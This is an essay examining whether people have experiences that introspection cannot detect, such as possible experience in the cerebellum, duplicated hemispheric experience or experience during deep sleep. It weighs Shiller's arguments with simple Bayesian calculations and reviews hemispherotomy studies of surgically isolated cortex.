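Shiller starts with experiences that are hard to detect. Someone absorbed in a lecture may not notice the hum of the air conditioning, but the hum could still be part of their experience, and they could detect it by paying attention. Other experiences might take more effort to detect. Shiller thinks it would be arbitrary to allow for experiences that are extremely hard to detect but not for ones that are impossible to detect.

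Brain damage may provide extreme cases of people denying experiences they have. Patients with visual extinction can identify a single object on either side, but when there is one on each side, they say they don't see the one on the left. Muehlhauser quotes Ned Block's description of one such patient, G.K. When G.K. denied seeing a face on the left, a brain area that responds to faces was almost as active as when he reported seeing one. Perhaps he experienced the face but couldn't attend to it, and so didn't know that he had. But Block acknowledges that the scan is equally compatible with the view that this activity isn't enough on its own for an experience.

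Shiller next argues that an experience needn't affect a person's beliefs at all. Someone looking at a rose might judge that they are experiencing rose-red, or red, or just some colour, and they might be certain of this or have only a slight inkling. Shiller argues that any minimum level of detail or confidence required of introspection would be arbitrary, and concludes that there isn't one.

These two arguments have the same weakness. Someone could hold that every experience must be able to make *some* difference, however small, to what the person believes, without setting an arbitrary minimum for that difference. Similarly, a sound can keep getting quieter and still be a sound, but it must have some volume.

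The argument from animals is more persuasive. Many animals probably can't form beliefs about their own experiences, because they lack the concepts or the right kind of brain. If they feel pain anyway, their pain is hidden in Shiller's sense. So experience can exist without introspection, unless we deny that these animals feel anything. But this doesn't show that a creature that *can* introspect has experiences it misses.

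Finally, Shiller appeals to a principle derived from David Hume, that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. If an experience and a belief about it are distinct, either could exist without the other. Chalmers thinks some beliefs contain the experiences they are about, but Shiller replies that these beliefs also have other parts, and the experience could exist without those parts. The argument works if we accept both Hume's principle and Shiller's second assumption, but a higher-order theorist will reject that assumption.

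### Would introspection miss anything?

Shiller notes that it is easy to show that hidden experiences are possible. His main reason for thinking that we actually have them is a comparison with vision. We can't see ultraviolet light or very small objects, because seeing them wouldn't have helped our ancestors enough to justify the biological resources required. Introspection presumably takes resources too, since brains don't automatically form beliefs about their own states. If it still detected every experience we have, it would be an exceptional faculty, and we have no particular reason to think it is one.

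Shiller considers two replies. The first is that knowing about all of our experiences might have been useful, but many animals seem to manage without knowing about any of theirs. The second is that a mechanism evolved to detect some experiences might happen to detect them all. Shiller doubts this, because if experiences arise in different ways in different parts of the brain, introspection might have needed a separate adaptation to reach each of them.

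Introspection misses a lot of what happens in the brain. Muehlhauser quotes Graziano's remark that nobody can introspect their synapses or the way the brain regulates its blood flow. We can report something only if information about it reaches the parts of the brain that control speech.

But the comparison with vision assumes there is something for introspection to miss. We know that ultraviolet light exists because instruments detect it, but no instrument detects experiences that introspection misses. If experiences occur only in brain systems that introspection can access, it wouldn't be exceptional for introspection to detect them all. So Shiller's argument depends on how likely it is that experiences occur elsewhere in the brain.

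### Where hidden experiences might be

Shiller suggests five kinds of hidden experience:

- **Experiences in remote regions.** The cerebellum has at least half of the brain's neurons. It receives information about balance, muscle tension and the position of the limbs, and uses this to guide movement. Shiller thinks the case for experience there is about as strong as the case for experience in relatively simple vertebrates. We wouldn't expect to know about it, because the cerebellum has few connections to the parts of the cortex that probably support introspection.
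- **Duplicate experiences.** The two hemispheres process much of the same sensory information. If each produces its own experience after surgeons separate them, each may do so in a healthy brain as well. A person would then have pairs of nearly identical experiences and never notice that there were two.
- **Static.** Neurons sometimes fire at random. This might produce experiences in the way that interference makes a radio crackle, and a well-designed faculty of introspection would ignore them.
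- **Experiences in deep sleep.** The neurons that produce experiences during the day stay active at night, and sleep may switch off introspection along with memory.
- **Constant experiences.** A feeling that never changed would give us no new reason to do anything, so there would be little point in being able to detect it.

Researchers have some evidence about experience during sleep because they can wake people and ask. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, cite three studies in which people woken from non-REM sleep reported no experience 22–50% of the time. In a larger survey of the deepest stage, they reported none about 70% of the time. Many of the others said they had been dreaming but couldn't say what about. People can therefore lose the details of a dream within moments of waking, and some of those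 who reported nothing may have forgotten a whole dream. However, a forgotten dream may have been open to introspection while it was happening.

Shiller argues that even if each of the five is fairly unlikely, we probably have at least one of them. If each had a probability of 0.1 and they were independent, the probability of at least one would be:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

But they aren't independent, because none of the five can exist if experience requires access. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that experience doesn't require access, and that each kind then has a 0.5 chance of existing. Each still has an overall probability of 0.1, but the probability of at least one is now:

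0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.19

Adding more candidates could never raise this above 0.2, so the number of places where hidden experiences might occur matters much less than whether experience can occur without access.

### What a denial adds

Suppose we start by giving experience in the cerebellum a probability of 0.10, and that speech has no access to it. A person will then say "I feel nothing there" whether or not there is any experience, so the probability after the denial is:

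(0.10 × 1) ÷ [(0.10 × 1) + (0.90 × 1)] = 0.10

Asking again won't help, and neither will asking a million other people.

Perhaps the separation isn't complete, and an experience in the cerebellum would occasionally affect what the person said. If it lowered the chance of a denial from 1 to 0.8, a denial would be weak evidence against it:

(0.10 × 0.8) ÷ [(0.10 × 0.8) + (0.90 × 1)] ≈ 0.08

In this case, ten independent denials would reduce the probability of experience to about 0.01. But repeated denials probably wouldn't be independent, since whatever kept the experience out of speech once would probably do so again.

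None of this is evidence that the cerebellum feels anything. The starting probability of 0.10 is invented, and someone with good reason to start at 0.001 should keep that estimate. Split-brain patients can at least choose the correct card with the left hand, and Hilgard's hypnotised volunteers gave a second rating of their pain. The cerebellum helps produce smooth movements, but nobody has shown that this requires experience.

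Shiller argues that being directly acquainted with our own experience isn't enough to justify believing that there's nothing else in it. This answers the objection that we may know what our experience lacks through acquaintance, without inferring it from what we say. He shows the reader a grid of grey dots and a sample of a shade that isn't in the grid, an example based on an argument by Ernest Sosa. The reader is acquainted with the experience of the whole grid as soon as they see it, but isn't justified in believing that the shade is missing until they have looked through the dots.

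Several philosophers have tried to say what more is needed to justify an introspective belief, and many of their answers involve attention. Attention doesn't help with hidden experiences, because although we can search a grid for a missing shade, we can't search the cerebellum if introspection has no connection to it. Sosa argues that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Shiller replies that if we had no hidden experiences and happened to have evolved to believe that we had none, our belief would be reliable only by luck.

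### Conscious parts of a conscious brain

Since a denial can't settle the question, we need to consider what else would make experience in such a part likely or unlikely. Fischer and colleagues set out an argument in favour:

1. Some parts of the brain would be conscious if they operated in isolation.
2. If a part would be conscious in isolation, it is also conscious when it belongs to a larger conscious system.
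3. So some parts of the brain are conscious.

The motivation for the second step is a thought experiment that Block published in 1978. Each of a billion people in China gets a two-way radio and follows simple rules, so that together they reproduce the workings of one person's mind for an hour. Block meant this as an objection to functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of its role in a larger system. Functionalism seems to imply that the whole arrangement would have a mind. Some philosophers accept that it would. In that case a conscious system can have conscious parts, since the people with the radios are still conscious. Others avoid this result by adding a rule that no conscious system can be part of another, as integrated information theory does.

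The usual support for the first step is a comparison with small animals. Some insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. If such an insect is conscious, a much larger part of a human brain might be too. St. Jules also argues that global workspace theory has trouble ruling this out, because information can be available throughout one part of the brain without reaching the rest. Unless reaching the whole brain is special in some way, that part should have experiences of its own.

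Fischer and colleagues assign very low probabilities to the claims behind this argument. They point out that under functionalism, a system's size doesn't determine whether it is conscious. A fruit fly's 200,000 neurons evolved to keep the fly alive, whereas any 200,000 neurons in a human brain evolved to make a small contribution to a much larger system. We have no reason to expect the two groups to work the same way.

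They also argue that most theories of consciousness have direct support only as accounts of which brain activity goes with people's *reports* of experience. If a certain kind of activity accompanies reported experience in a whole person, it doesn't follow that the same activity would be enough for experience in a part that reports nothing. This is a good reason not to apply such theories to the cerebellum with any confidence, but not a reason to think the cerebellum lacks experience, because theories based on reports provide little evidence either way about parts that don't report.

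These objections are weaker when applied to the hemispheres. The philosopher Roelofs, commenting on this work, calls the hemispheres an especially promising case, because people who have had one removed show what the other can do alone. These people are plainly conscious. It remains uncertain whether a hemisphere that can support a mind on its own still has separate experiences when connected to the other. The connection might instead make the two work as one system, with one set of experiences.

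Even a small probability of conscious parts could matter to anyone trying to add up how much pleasure and pain there is in the world. In one of Fischer and colleagues' examples, a human brain contains 400 conscious parts if the first two steps of the argument are true and only one subject otherwise. If each step has a probability of 0.2, the expected number of subjects is:

(0.2 × 0.2 × 400) + (0.96 × 1) ≈ 17

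They advise against acting on such estimates, because the probabilities are little more than guesses and we may never get evidence to improve them. The example also assumes that the parts don't overlap. Roelofs sees no good reason to assume this, and thinks that without the assumption there may be no definite number of subjects to count.

### Parsimony, unity and access

A simpler reply is that we shouldn't believe in extra experiences without evidence for them. The research organisation Rethink Priorities takes this approach to whether a single animal might contain several subjects. That work assigns a probability of up to 0.1 to a split-brain patient having more than one subject, and no more than 0.025 to an octopus having one subject in its central brain and another in each arm.

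Shiller considers parsimony a fairly weak consideration, but it seems a good reason to give a low probability to static and constant experiences, because everything we observe would be the same without them. Parsimony less clearly counts against duplicate experiences. Anyone who denies them has to explain why a hemisphere stops having experiences of its own when it is connected to the other, and that explanation may also complicate the theory.

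Another reply appeals to the unity of consciousness. We normally see, hear and feel things together, as parts of one overall experience. If everything a person experiences at one time must be unified in this way, an experience isolated in the cerebellum can't be that person's, though it could still belong to the cerebellum. Unity also doesn't rule out every hidden experience of the person's own. A constant hum might be part of their overall experience even if they could never pick it out. And our main evidence for unity is introspection, which can show only that the experiences we detect are unified.

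Theories that require wide access give a much stronger reason to reject hidden experiences than a person's denial does. If global workspace theory is right that information must be available across the whole brain to be conscious, then nothing isolated in the cerebellum is conscious. The denial "Nothing is felt there" would be true, but the reason to believe it would be the evidence for the theory, and the denial itself would add nothing. By contrast, Muehlhauser reports that supporters of integrated information theory think a great many processes we usually call unconscious are conscious, although he doesn't consider the theory well enough confirmed for us to rely on this.

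### Surgically isolated cortex

To make progress without choosing a theory, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on what the person says. They can look for it in patients who have had a hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy. Surgeons cut the connections between a damaged part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, and the rest of the brain, but leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply intact. Unlike the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient, the isolated cortex can't receive signals from the senses (apart from smell in some cases) or move a hand.

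Bayne, Seth and Massimini, in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, ask whether isolated cortex could be conscious even though speech cannot reach it. They also ask whose experience it would be. The patient might be one subject with two streams of experience, or the isolated cortex might have a separate subject whose interests differ from the patient's. In either case, the patient would say that nothing feels odd.

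Brain scans initially made isolated consciousness look more plausible. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) studied two children who had had the operation. According to Colombo's group, the isolated hemispheres still had organised networks of activity despite reduced blood flow. A computer classifier matched this activity to the pattern seen in patients in a minimally conscious state.

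Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) report in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* that this network, which is active when people daydream or think about themselves, remains active in the isolated hemisphere. According to Humboldt University of Berlin, they compared 26 patients with 24 healthy people. But the network can also persist in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and in coma, so its presence is weak evidence of experience.

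Colombo and colleagues measured the brain's electrical activity in ten children before and after surgery. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the side and back of the brain in the other three. All ten were awake during the recordings, and the researchers made the postoperative recordings on average about 20 months after the operation.

In deep sleep, slow waves dominate the brain's electrical activity. To measure this, the researchers calculated how steeply the power of the signal falls as its frequency rises:

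log(power) = a + b × log(frequency)

Here *a* sets the overall level and *b* is the *spectral exponent*. A more negative exponent means more of the power is in slow waves. After surgery, the exponent became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children. The researchers compared the results with recordings from 44 healthy children, awake and asleep. The connected side of the patients' brains looked awake, while the isolated side had values typical of the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep. Nine of the ten isolated regions had values outside the range for waking children.

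Colombo's group concludes that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. This evidence can change the probability in a way that the children's own statements can't. Suppose that slow waves like these would appear in 95% of isolated regions without experience and 30% of those with it. Starting from 0.10, finding them lowers the probability of experience to:

(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ [(0.10 × 0.30) + (0.90 × 0.95)] ≈ 0.03

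The percentages are invented, and the true ones are hard to estimate. People sometimes report dreams when woken from sleep with strong slow waves, and the waves also occur in conscious people with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition. Marcello Massimini, the study's senior author, says in Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* that using slow waves as a sign of unconsciousness is "not watertight". The isolated cortex's waves are also smaller and longer than those of ordinary sleep, and it lacks the short bursts called spindles, which depend on a deeper structure, the thalamus. Scalp electrodes could also miss a small area that was behaving differently.

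A more basic difficulty is that nobody can check whether brain measures of consciousness still work in isolated tissue. Bayne, Seth and Massimini proposed using these measures to look for isolated consciousness. Soon afterwards, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, Cecconi, Laureys and Annen pointed out that researchers had validated the measures against ordinary signs of consciousness, which isolated tissue can't produce.

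Bayne and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. People who are dreaming or under the anaesthetic ketamine may be unable to respond, but can describe their experiences afterwards. A measure of how complex the brain's response is to a magnetic pulse detects consciousness well in both groups. So researchers can test a measure on people who are temporarily cut off from the world. Trusting that measure in tissue that will never be reconnected requires a further inference, but it is more reasonable than trusting a denial from a speaker with no access to the tissue.

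The results for isolated cortex are weak evidence about whether a healthy brain has duplicate experiences. The operation cuts one hemisphere off from the brainstem and thalamus, which normally help keep the cortex awake. The other hemisphere also loses its links to the isolated one, but it keeps its connections to the brainstem and thalamus and shows no significant slowing. In a healthy person, both hemispheres have these connections, so both are awake.

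The answer also depends on what the deeper structures contribute. Bayne and colleagues describe two possibilities. These structures might only trigger consciousness in the cortex, in which case electrical or chemical stimulation might replace them. Or they might be part of the system that has the experience. If so, a disconnected hemisphere could not be conscious by itself, however much researchers stimulated it, and two hemispheres joined to one brainstem would share part of whatever produces their experiences.

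Nobody can yet apply the same test to the cerebellum. Researchers learned what slow waves in the cortex tend to indicate by waking sleepers and questioning them, but nobody has ever reported an experience in their cerebellum.
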